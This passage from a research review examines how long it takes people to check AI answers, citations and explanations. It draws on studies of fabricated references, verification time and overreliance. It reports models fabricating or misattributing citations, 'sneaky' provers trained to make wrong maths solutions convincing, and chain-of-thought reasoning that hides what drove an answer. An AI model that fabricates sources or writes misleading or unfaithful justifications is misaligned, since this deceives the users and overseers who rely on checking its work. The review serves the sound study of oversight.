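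These results can help a checker decide where to look first. A sentence that reports one fact from one document is more likely to be sound than one that combines several sources, and a report based on a very long search deserves more checking than one based on a shorter search.

### Why unsupported citations take longer to detect

A database lookup exposes most fabricated references, and Xu and colleagues showed that software can check hundreds of thousands of references this way. A lookup also catches references that combine details from different papers. In one case, a model gave the exact title of a study on cardiovascular fat tissue with the identifier of an orthodontics paper.

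A citation can link to a working, relevant page that doesn't support the claim. In Onweller and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4, all the links worked and 94% of the pages were relevant, but 52% of the claims failed. A reader who rejected only dead links and irrelevant pages would have caught at most about one in eight of the failures. To find the rest, the reader would have had to compare the claims with the text of the pages.

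Sometimes the comparison is easy once the reader finds the right line. One of the investment reports said that the UK's competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. It cited the regulator's own page about the case, but the timetable on that page gave the closing date as 3 November.

Other errors take some knowledge of the field to catch. In *CompareDR*, Gemini answered a question about removing alcohol from wine by describing a technology called the spinning cone column. It gave operating temperatures and claimed complete recovery of the aroma, citing a study of wine dealcoholisation. The study was about a different technology, GoLo, which has no moving parts and runs under different conditions. A reader who searched the study for "aroma" or "temperature" would have found passages that seemed relevant, and would have had to notice that they described GoLo to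 catch the error.

### Why the published rates differ so much

Some of the variation comes from differences between the assistants, such as whether they can search the web. But a model with search turned on may not use it. Wu and colleagues had to rewrite their SourceCheckup prompt before GPT-4 would search. This may help explain why turning on search together with step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect on fabrication in *GHOSTCITE*.

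Fabrication rates also vary by field. Xu and colleagues found an average rate of 29% in computational linguistics and 80% in digital libraries. Models fabricated 28% of the references dated 2000 and 99% of those dated 2025. The real papers they cited repeatedly were famous ones that appear often in training data. Fields still differ when models can search. With search on, 4% of the links Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in mathematics failed to open, compared with 17% in medicine.

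Studies also differ in whether they count unsupported statements or the answers that contain them. GPT-4 with search left 30% of its statements unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one. Even a low rate per statement can affect many answers. If an answer makes ten statements and each independently has a 5% chance of being unsupported, the answer has about a 40% chance of containing at least one unsupported statement.

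How a study divides sentences into claims has a similar effect. SourceCheckup split a sentence about an iron disorder into two statements, one giving the rate of disease in men (28.4%) and the other the rate in women (1.2%). If a source confirmed only the figure for men, checking the sentence as a whole would produce one failure out of one, while checking each statement separately would produce one failure out of two.

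Declining to answer can make a model look more accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate in the biomedical test, at 10% of all responses, but it declined to give a reference in 52% of them. Of the references it gave, 21% were fabricated. Declining is better than inventing a reference, but readers deciding how far to trust a reference need the 21% figure.

Finally, researchers have to decide how to count pages they cannot open. Of GPT-5.1's links, 18% went to Reddit, which blocks many automated requests. The researchers opened a sample of these links by hand, found that those in the sample worked, and counted all the Reddit links as live. This gave GPT-5.1 a failure rate of 8%, which would have been 27% if they had counted the Reddit links as dead. The same choice affects the financial reports, where Gemini's unsupported claims fell from 17% to 12% between the two formats,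 while the share that could not be checked rose from 13% to 43%.

Some of these unresolved claims turn out to be sound. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an audit of AI research systems in which 172 checks on competing systems first ended without a verdict. GPT-6 Astra then searched for more evidence and found support for 113 of the claims, judged that 34 had drifted from their evidence, and could not settle the other 25. Human reviewers changed 6 of the 20 verdicts they examined. Still, counting all 172 as failures would have greatly overstated the error rate, and leaving them out would have hidden some real errors.

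## How long does a check take, and which form of answer shortens it?

The break-even formula also depends on v, the time it takes to check one claim. In timed tests, people usually took 20 seconds to a minute to compare a short text with the sources it cited. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, found that people took up to three times as long to check a freely written sentence as one built from quotations, but rated the freer answers as more useful.

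### Measuring support and time

Before timing a check, researchers need a rule for deciding whether a source supports a statement. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) provides one that later studies have adopted. A source supports a statement if a reader could truthfully say "According to the source" and then repeat the statement. Worledge and colleagues trained their annotators with an answer that gave OPEC's membership in January 2020 as 13 countries and cited a page that gave 12. The citation fails because "According to the page, OPEC had 13 members" is false.

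The reader may have to interpret a statement before checking it. In another training example, a sentence begins "This recognition in 1901", and only the sentence before it shows that this was the first Nobel Prize in Physics. The source has to support what the sentence means in context.

Liu, Zhang and Liang's test of search engines measured citation precision and citation coverage. A citation is precise if it supports at least one claim in its sentence, and a sentence is covered if its citations support every claim. For example, Gemini wrote that a Lana Del Rey song was released in 2013 on the soundtrack for *The Great Gatsby*. The cited page confirmed that the film used the song, so the citation was precise. But Worledge and colleagues judged that the page did not support the claim about the 2013 release, so the sentence was not covered.

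Time to verify, or T2V, is the time a person takes to decide whether a sentence is covered. In Worledge and colleagues' study, the timer ran until the annotator submitted a verdict. The sentence appeared on screen next to its sources, with the cited passages highlighted, so T2V leaves out the time it takes to find and open a source.

People read at different speeds and get faster with practice, so Worledge and colleagues divided each time by the same annotator's average for sentences in quoted answers. If one annotator takes 20 seconds to check a quoted sentence and 40 to check a freely written one, and another takes 40 and 80, both have a relative T2V of 2 for the freely written sentence. The correction mattered because only 14 of the 31 annotators returned about a month later to check the last two systems. If those 14 were quick readers, raw seconds would have made the last two systems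 look easier to check. The 14 annotators also checked quoted answers again, which gave each of them an up-to-date baseline.

### Five forms of answer

The annotators were crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small paid tasks online. They judged answers to 480 questions from four sets: ordinary Google searches, searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that require combining facts from several sources, and requests for medical advice. No annotator checked citations for two forms of answer to the same question, because already knowing the sources would have made the second check faster.

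Worledge and colleagues tested seven systems. Five each gave a different form of answer, from a list of source passages to free synthesis. For each question, these five used the same source material. GPT-4 wrote the quoted answer and then revised it to produce the three freer forms. The other two systems, GPT-4 with citations added afterwards and Google's Gemini, show how the results change when the answer doesn't start from chosen quotations.

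| System | How it uses sources | Average words | Citations per cited sentence | Sentences not fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets | Lists source passages of about 1,000 characters | 236 | – | – |
| Quoted | Joins word-for-word quotations with a few linking words | 57 | 1.19 | 10% |
| Paraphrased | Rewords the quotations and keeps all their information | 60 | 1.33 | 11% |
| Entailed | Condenses the quotations and draws conclusions, but adds no claims | 33 | 1.90 | 15% |
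| Abstractive | May also add claims from outside the sources | 38 | 1.75 | 24% |
| GPT-4 + Vertex | Answers without sources, after which a Google service looks for citations | 34 | 3.14 | 57% |
| Gemini | Answers, then marks supporting web pages with its "double-check" feature | 48 | 1.00 | 83% |

Rewording a quoted answer without changing its information raised T2V by more than 40%. Sentences from GPT-4 + Vertex took three times as long to check as quoted ones, partly because unsupported sentences take longer to check and the freer systems wrote more of them. But T2V also rose with freedom when Worledge and colleagues looked only at fully supported sentences. The number of citations doesn't fully explain the increase either, since Gemini gave at most one citation per sentence and its sentences still took longer to check than those in any of the forms based on chosen quotations.

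Worledge and colleagues report that perceived utility rose by as much as 200% from the snippets to the freest answers. Annotators rated utility from 1 to 3, so a 200% rise would require every list of snippets to score 1 and every free answer to score 3. The figure may come from a rescaled score, or it may mean that the rating roughly doubled. Either way, it measures how useful an answer seemed to people who often couldn't tell whether it was correct.

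For third-graders, paraphrasing raised utility because it replaced words such as "bicameral" and "synodical". For medical questions and questions that require combining facts, paraphrasing did not help, and utility rose only when the system was free to condense the material and draw a conclusion.

T2V is measured per sentence, and a condensed answer has fewer sentences. Worledge and colleagues also timed how long it took to check whole answers in which every sentence had a citation. Entailed and abstractive answers took about as long as quoted ones or longer, despite being much shorter. Paraphrased answers also took longer, since they have as many words as quoted answers but no quotation marks to guide the reader. These results were noisier, and the free answers with a citation for every sentence may have been the easiest to check. Condensing an answer seems to offset some of the extra time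 per sentence without saving time overall.

### Why the more useful answer is harder to check

One of the questions was whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, came from the same country. The quoted answer consists of four quotations, each from its own source:

- *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* is an Argentine film directed by Enrique Dawi.
- Dawi was an Argentine director.
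- *Joy Division* is a British, German and Hungarian film directed by Reg Traviss.
- Traviss is a British director.

Each quotation is easy to confirm, but the answer never says "no". Readers have to work that out for themselves.

The paraphrased answer doesn't include a "no" either, and its rewording creates new work. A checker has to decide whether its statement that Dawi "was recognized for his contributions to Argentine cinema" means he was an Argentine director, since a foreigner could also contribute to Argentine cinema.

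The entailed answer is a single sentence that says no, because the Argentine Enrique Dawi directed one film and the British filmmaker Reg Traviss directed the other. This is the answer the user wanted, but checking it requires separating four facts, finding each one in the sources and confirming that the conclusion follows. The sentence cites the first, third and fourth sources but not the second, whose quotation gives Dawi's nationality. The first source's quotation only calls the film Argentine. Unless the rest of that source gives his nationality, a strict checker would have to mark the sentence as not fully supported, although it is true.

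The conclusion can also be wrong when the facts are right. When asked which of two films had the earlier-born director, Gemini gave the birth years as 1956 and 1937 but chose the director born in 1956. A reader who checked only the dates would have missed the mistake.

Missing support is also easier to spot in quoted answers. Of the sentences in quoted answers that lacked full support, 68% had no citation, which a reader can see at a glance. In entailed answers, 67% of the sentences without full support had citations that supported some of their claims, so the reader had to check every citation to find what was missing.

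Worledge and colleagues suggest snippets or quotations for lawyers looking through legal documents and researchers looking for relevant papers, and free synthesis for brainstorming, where errors matter little. Medical notes and simplified legal documents are the hardest cases because they need both rewriting and careful checks.

### Choosing the evidence before writing

Many systems write a sentence first and then look for a source. Shannon Shen, who helped develop one of the alternatives below, says in MIT EECS's *Making it easier to verify an AI model’s responses* that designers usually treat citations as an afterthought and don't consider the effort of sifting through them.

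Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reversed the order. Their system has three steps:

1. The model selects short passages from the source documents that are relevant to the task.
2. It sorts these passages into groups, one for each sentence of the answer.
3. It writes the sentences one at a time, using only the passages in that sentence's group as its material.

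The selected passages then serve as the citations. They were about 45 times shorter on average than the citations from ALCE, a prompting method that cites whole documents.

Crowdworkers took 47 seconds to check a summary of several documents from ALCE and 22 seconds to check one from the new method, a reduction of 53%. For answers to questions, the time fell by 41%, from 59 seconds to 35.

The effect on accuracy was mixed. The share of sentences fully supported by their citations rose from 87.6% to 94.4% for answers but fell from 89.3% to 79.9% for summaries. A short passage is less likely to contain every detail in a sentence. Of 109 sentences that failed, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence or the one next to it. Looking there takes the reader extra time, so the saving for summaries is probably somewhat smaller than the measured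 25 seconds.

Worledge and colleagues' results also support choosing the evidence first. In the forms of answer that GPT-4 based on chosen quotations, 95% to 100% of citations were precise. GPT-4 + Vertex and Gemini did worse. In a sample of precision errors from these two systems, about 70% involved a source that shared keywords with the sentence but didn't support it. One answer about plain English cited a guide to punctuation in technical standards, apparently because both mentioned being easy to understand.

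Asking for evidence also has drawbacks. *Highlighting Case Studies in LLM Literature Review of Interdisciplinary System Science* (2025) compared answers written directly with answers for which the model first collected quotations. Human judges rated the answers with quotations slightly less accurate, at 69%, and the model generated about four times as much text to produce them. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) tested FullCite, a method that ties citations to exact stretches of source text. FullCite identified evidence better than the baseline, but the passages it chose matched the meaning of the claims less closely.

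### Linking to the exact place

When an answer cites a whole paper, the reader has to find the passage. A page number narrows the search, and a link that opens the document at a highlighted sentence nearly eliminates it.

For data in tables, a link can be even more precise. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote summaries of basketball games from match statistics. In place of numbers and names, the model wrote references to fields in the data, such as the visiting team's city, and software then replaced each reference with the field's value. Readers can hover over a number in the finished summary to see which entry it came from.

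To test whether this helps, the researchers asked 60 people to check four summaries each, two with these links and two without. Some summaries contained a planted error, made by swapping one reference for another with a similar value. With the links, people took 20% less time on average and felt 5% more confident, but were no better at finding the errors. The links can't reveal every mistake, because the model still writes the words around each value. A correct score of 30 could appear in a sentence that wrongly calls it a player's best of the season.

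Highlighting produced a similar saving in *HoT* (2025), in which the model marks facts in the question and highlights them again where it uses them in its reasoning. Across 240 cases, users with highlights took 47 seconds on average to judge an answer, nearly 25% less than users without them. They judged 84% of the correct answers correctly but only 55% of the wrong ones, barely better than guessing, so the time saved is of little use if the faster checks are the ones that miss errors.

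The order of the evidence also matters. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) compared a fixed selection of evidence sentences with a ranked list that put the most useful evidence first. With the ranked list, people read 2.48 sentences before deciding, down from 3.85, and reached the right verdict 94% of the time instead of 74%. They read more than they needed in 10% of cases, compared with 35% for the fixed selection. This is one of the few designs here that both improved accuracy and reduced effort, although the study measured the number of sentences read, not the time taken.

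Some assistants browse websites on the user's behalf, and their answers can be hard to trace because the evidence is spread over a series of clicks. *HANSEL* (2026) tested a tool that presents the relevant evidence in an interactive view. People using the tool often started from the evidence instead of repeating the agent's logged actions in their own browser, as they did without it, and they reached correct verdicts faster and with less effort. The time comparison covers only the 88 trials that ended in a correct verdict, so it doesn't show how long people spent on checks that went wrong.

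Links that are easier to use may also lead people to check more. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 26 creative professionals an assistant that quoted from documents on climate storytelling. Each participant spent 20 minutes with a basic version, whose citations opened the source document, and 20 minutes with a version that also underlined each quotation in green, yellow or red according to how well it matched the source. Clicking the underlined text opened the document at the exact place.

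With the underlines, participants hovered over citations 21 times per session instead of 3.5. They also made more visits to the sources that lasted less than 30 seconds. Total time spent viewing sources rose from 105 seconds to 192, though the difference was not statistically significant, and participants didn't feel that checking had become easier. Each check may have taken less time, but participants made more of them, which is good for accuracy but doesn't save time.

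### When an accurate quotation misleads

Quoted answers were quick to check partly because software had matched each quotation to its source and the instructions told annotators that every quotation was exact. Users of an ordinary assistant don't have that guarantee. In Xu and colleagues' study, the model produced 1,340 quotations, and the software gave 84 of them a yellow or red underline. The researchers examined these 84 and found that 79 were wrong: 37 were fabricated, 36 were misattributed and 6 were paraphrases presented as quotations. Matching text is easy for software, so an assistant can do this part of the check before the user sees the answer.

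A perfect match still doesn't show that the source means what the quotation suggests. One answer in Worledge and colleagues' study quoted a web page as saying that the right to property in India is a legal right "but not a Fundamental Right". The page was a multiple-choice exercise, and the quoted sentence was one of the statements students had to judge true or false.

In another example, an answer about lithium batteries quoted a sentence on isolating lithium metal by electrolysis, then another saying that "these uses" consume more than three-quarters of lithium production. In the source, "these uses" referred to products such as ceramics, grease and batteries. Placed side by side, the two accurate quotations make a false statement about electrolysis.

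Worledge and colleagues found just three precision errors among 1,383 citations in quoted answers, all of them quotations taken out of context. But their annotators had only about a paragraph of source text to consider. In a research paper, the sentence that limits a finding may be many pages away from the finding, and someone who reads only the highlighted passage won't see it.

### From short passages to research papers

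The annotators' pay gives a rough idea of how long it took to check a whole answer. Worledge and colleagues paid $2.55 for a set of five answers at $16 an hour, which allows about 1.9 minutes per answer for two quality ratings and the citation checks. They paid $0.50 per seven answers for quality ratings alone, or about 16 seconds per answer, which leaves roughly 1.6 minutes for checking all the citations in a short answer. These are the times the researchers budgeted for, averaged over the five forms.

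A researcher who checks claims about scientific papers has a harder job than the crowdworkers, who read short passages, mostly on everyday subjects. An expert may read faster in a familiar field, but has to judge methods and statistics as well as wording. The systems are from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may cite better. But Worledge and colleagues doubted that better citations would necessarily be easier to check. The model used also affects error rates more than it affects the extra time people need to check reworded text.

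The threefold difference between forms may shrink when the source is a full paper. Suppose a check takes two minutes, with 90 seconds spent opening the paper and finding the passage and 30 seconds spent comparing the passage with the claim. If a freer wording triples only the comparison time, the check takes three minutes. With the other starting values unchanged, the break-even point falls from about 18 claims to about 14. If the whole check took three times as long, the break-even point would fall to about eight.

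In the same example, a link that opens the paper at the right passage could save more time than a change of wording. If the link cut the search from 90 seconds to 15, a check would take 45 seconds and the break-even point would rise to about 31 claims. Slobodkin and colleagues' test comes closest to this situation, because people using ALCE had to search whole documents for the evidence. The time savings of 41% and 53% in that test were about twice as large as those from links to table entries or highlights in the question, where there was less text to search.

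## Do explanations help people catch wrong answers?

Assistants often give reasons for an answer as well as sources. Some reasons let the reader test the answer, while others only describe how the model reached it. Suppose an assistant concludes that a drug trial was too small to detect a rare side effect. If it adds that the trial had 200 patients and that the side effect affects one person in 10,000, the reader can look up both numbers and see that the conclusion follows. If it instead says that it compared the trial with larger ones and gave it less weight, the reader can't confirm this by opening the paper.

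In experiments, explanations reduced overreliance (accepting a wrong AI answer) when they made the answer much quicker to check. Other explanations often made people more willing to accept the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

### When an explanation allows a test

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Its standard for success is complementary performance, meaning the person and the AI do better together than either would alone.

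One of their examples is whether a maze has a way through. Finding a route can take a long search, but if the AI draws one, a person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. In contrast, an AI that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend usually explains its prediction by showing how much weight it gave to facts such as the defendant's age. Even an accurate list of weights doesn't show whether the prediction is right.

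Whether an explanation helps people check an answer can depend on the question. If an AI highlights a sentence in a trusted source saying that Einstein was born in Ulm, that settles where he was born. But highlighting a film critic's praise for the special effects doesn't settle whether the review is positive, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible. Similarly, a highlighted sentence can confirm the number of patients in a trial, but it is less likely to settle whether the evidence favours a treatment.

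In mazes, how much an explanation helps also depends on the exact question. If the AI's path crosses a wall, that route fails, but there may be another. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to one of them is little help, and Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each. Similarly, a reader can't tell which of three research methods is best from an explanation of only one method's merits.

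Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from published studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five cases, and all five produced complementary performance, meaning the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people also achieved it with just the AI's answers and confidence scores. The pattern fits their argument well, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results had come out. Most of the 24 also used the same kind of explanation, which showed the features that influenced the AI, so other weaknesses of that format could account for some of the failures.

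Even a poor AI can be useful if people can reliably tell when it is right. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of images correctly and an AI that classifies only 10% correctly, with explanations that always reveal whether the AI is right. The person accepts the AI's correct answers and classifies the other images unaided, for an expected accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. This calculation leaves out the time spent checking, which could easily outweigh a gain of two percentage points.

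### Mazes and the cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed and tested the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, often without being aware of it. On this view, many people will accept the AI's answer if checking its explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance when they make checking much easier, and people should check more when a correct answer is worth more to them.

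Across five experiments, 731 people worked on mazes online with a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The first experiment had 340 participants and three sizes of maze. In mazes of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares, the highlighted path did not clearly change overreliance. In mazes of 50 × 50 squares, which are much harder to solve by hand, the path reduced overreliance and raised accuracy.

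In the second experiment, some people received written directions, such as "left, up, right", instead of the highlighted path. The directions contained the same information but took more effort to follow. People who received them accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as those who received no explanation. In a third experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to zero, but only 15 people saw this version.

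In the fourth experiment, 114 people earned a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and they accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher. In the fifth, 76 people valued explanations more when the explanations were easier to follow or the mazes were harder.

These results are good evidence that overreliance isn't inevitable and depends on the effort and rewards involved. But the mazes are a favourable case, because every wrong answer came with a visible error. An AI research assistant can give a consistent explanation based on a number that isn't in the paper. Its explanations also tend to be more like the written directions than the highlighted path, since readers have to match each sentence to a passage in the source. That may be one reason people check quoted answers faster than reworded ones.

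### Explanations compared with sources

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared explanations with source material in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Eighty crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, each judged whether 20 claims were true, with no time limit. Half the claims were false, and all came from a game in which people write claims based on Wikipedia to fool other players.

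One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, an explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) based on those paragraphs, both the paragraphs and the explanation, or a pair of ChatGPT arguments for and against the claim. The table separates the claims by whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was right or wrong about them.

| What people saw | Minutes per claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
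|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | – | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 2.5 | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 1.0 | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 2.7 | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | – | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with the explanation and 73% with the paragraphs, compared with 59% when they saw only the claim. Reading the explanation instead of the paragraphs saved a minute and a half per claim with no loss of average accuracy. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than if they had seen only the claim. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they mostly didn't notice the difference. ChatGPT's own verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people who saw its explanation would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it.

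Explanations would look better on average if the model were more accurate. At the rates in the table, people would be equally accurate with explanations or paragraphs if the model were right about 70% of the time, and more accurate with explanations if it were right more often. But the purpose of checking an AI's work is to find its errors, and people with only the explanation missed about two thirds of them. At that miss rate, the upper bound on the error rate after ten clean checks would rise from 26% to 74%.

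When people did catch a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. One true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT judged it false, but then wrote that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in a Bronx cemetery. One participant noticed that this explanation supported the claim.

Seeing arguments for and against a claim reduced overreliance but made people less accurate when the ordinary explanation was right. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for career wins. ChatGPT correctly put him fifth when arguing against the claim, but when arguing for it, ChatGPT repeated that he was third and attributed this to Wikipedia. Readers had to choose between two confident statements without seeing the source. Overall, the two-sided arguments were not significantly better than the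 Wikipedia paragraphs.

A larger experiment supports several of these findings. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. The answers varied in whether they were correct, had an explanation and had clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources made them rely less on incorrect answers and more on correct ones, though this increase was smaller than the one from explanations.

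People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, though only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. Si and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding paragraphs to an explanation, but accuracy rose from 35% to 43% when the explanation was wrong. With 16 people per group, their study could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

### Training models to write solutions people can check

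Another approach is to train the model to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They call a solution legible if a reader can understand it well enough to spot any errors. A legible solution doesn't necessarily show how the model reasoned, since a model could find an answer one way and justify it in another.

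OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes a model trained only to get the right answer. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, used several approaches to each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging these as judging less optimised ones.

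The alternative method trains two models in alternating rounds. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A much larger model, the prover, writes the solutions. It earns a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. The researchers then add the prover's solutions to the verifier's training data, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next.

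Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check. They collected 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors, again with a 45-second limit. As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, these solutions were as legible as those from before training, and more of them were correct.

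However, the method improved correctness only about half as much as training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the original figures as 60% of problems solved with the method and 80% without it.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution to make it easier to check. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals. This suggests the loss is avoidable, but they used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

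A misleading explanation may differ only slightly from a sound one, as the sneaky solutions show. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution restated these facts correctly but then multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three to get Shawna's age, and concluded that the father was 75. The multiplications were correct, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have missed the error. In a small pilot, people became worse at judging sneaky solutions as training continued, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot's design may have affected the result.

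This training requires problems with known answers, which open research questions rarely have. Readers can also check a maths solution using only the problem and the solution, but they may still need to open a paper to check a clear claim about it.

### Why stated reasoning may not explain an answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can leave out something that determined the answer. Researchers often test for this by adding a hint to the question, such as a suggestion that the answer is C. If the hint changes the model's answer but doesn't appear in the chain of thought, the reasoning is not faithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what produced the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which the chain of thought showed the model's reliance on such hints less than 20% of the time.

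*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes another test. Researchers change the factors in the question that the model's reasoning presents as decisive, then check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies it should.

The results vary by model and task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes evidence that models can keep writing reasoning long after reaching an answer. It also cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when solving the problem requires it. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), a comparison of three reasoning models found them substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though it used only one type of hint. The 20% figure therefore doesn't apply to all reasoning. Users of commercial assistants also usually see a summary instead of the full text, which can omit more of the reasoning.

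Whether an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer matters less when the reader is checking a factual claim. If an assistant reports that a trial enrolled 312 patients and cites page 4, the reader can check the number there, however the model arrived at it. Fok and Weld similarly argue that, for single decisions, an unfaithful explanation can still help if it makes the answer easy to verify, while a faithful one, such as the full list of a large model's numerical weights, may be useless for this.

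Faithfulness matters more when the reader relies on the assistant's account of its own choices. An assistant may say that it left out a study because the sample was too small. The reader can confirm that the sample was small, but this doesn't show that size was the real reason. The wording of the question could have acted like a hint and led the assistant to favour studies that agreed with it. The reader can test the stated reason by checking whether the assistant kept other studies that were just as small.

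### Does seeing the reasoning help people judge an answer?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations help people catch wrong answers in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave secondary school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong.

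| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures support this for one-sided arguments, but seeing the full reasoning made people more likely to accept only the correct answers. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance. The apparent benefit of showing arguments both for and against an answer could also be due to chance, although Si and colleagues also found that showing both reduced overreliance.

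No group judged more than about 60% of the answers correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, since most participants had no good way to test the answers. Participants were also poor at telling whether an explanation helped them. When they rated the full reasoning as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they rated it as unhelpful.

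Some errors in reasoning are easier to see than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people an AI's moral judgement about a scenario with a picture, along with its reasoning. The researchers had planted errors in some of the reasoning, and each participant judged whether one example contained a factual or logical error. People flagged 69% of examples with contradictions and 66% of those with invented details, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 16% of examples with no planted error. Confident wording, such as "definitely" or "without doubt", made people less likely to report a problem.

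Readers can find a contradiction within the text, and here they could check invented details against the picture and scenario. To notice a missing step, they had to work out for themselves which steps the reasoning needed. Experts may be better at this, as the earlier experiment with physicians suggests. Park and colleagues asked people directly whether there was an error, so someone reading an assistant's answer for its content would probably notice fewer errors.

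## Is checking an AI's data extraction faster than doing it by hand?

Systematic reviewers check facts taken from research papers as part of their job, whereas most people in those experiments judged answers unrelated to their own work. Several teams have timed reviewers working with and without AI. Correcting an AI's draft usually took less time than extracting the data by hand. The reported time savings range from 16% to more than 90%, partly because the teams timed different parts of the work.

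### Why systematic reviews are a good test

A systematic review answers a question by finding all the studies that meet criteria set in advance and combining their results. The reviewers write a protocol, search databases and screen what they find. They then do data extraction, copying specified facts and figures from each study into a table. For a drug trial, the table might include the dose, the number of participants, the funding source and the effect on the main outcome.

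Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, cite research suggesting that people make errors in about 15% of the items they extract, though most are minor, such as rounding mistakes. Many reviews therefore already use a second person. Cochrane, a network of researchers known for rigorous reviews, requires two people to extract outcome data independently, according to *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026). When time or money is short, one person may extract the data and another verify it against the papers.

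Errors can remain after a second person checks extracted data. Abogunrin, Muir and colleagues (2025), in *How much can we save by applying artificial intelligence in evidence synthesis?*, collected time savings from 25 studies. One person extracted the data and another validated it. Their table lists a potential saving of 24.4 hours over 75 trials for one tool, but the original paper, Gates, Gates and colleagues' *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials* (2021), gives 14.4 hours. The table also lists the tool's task as screening abstracts, when it was data extraction.

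Data extraction is a good test of the trade-off because researchers can time the same task done by hand and with AI. It is also easier to check than most of what an AI research assistant writes. The checker already has the right paper and doesn't have to judge whether the evidence as a whole supports a conclusion. The form also lists every item in advance, so an omission leaves an empty cell.

### A test inside six reviews

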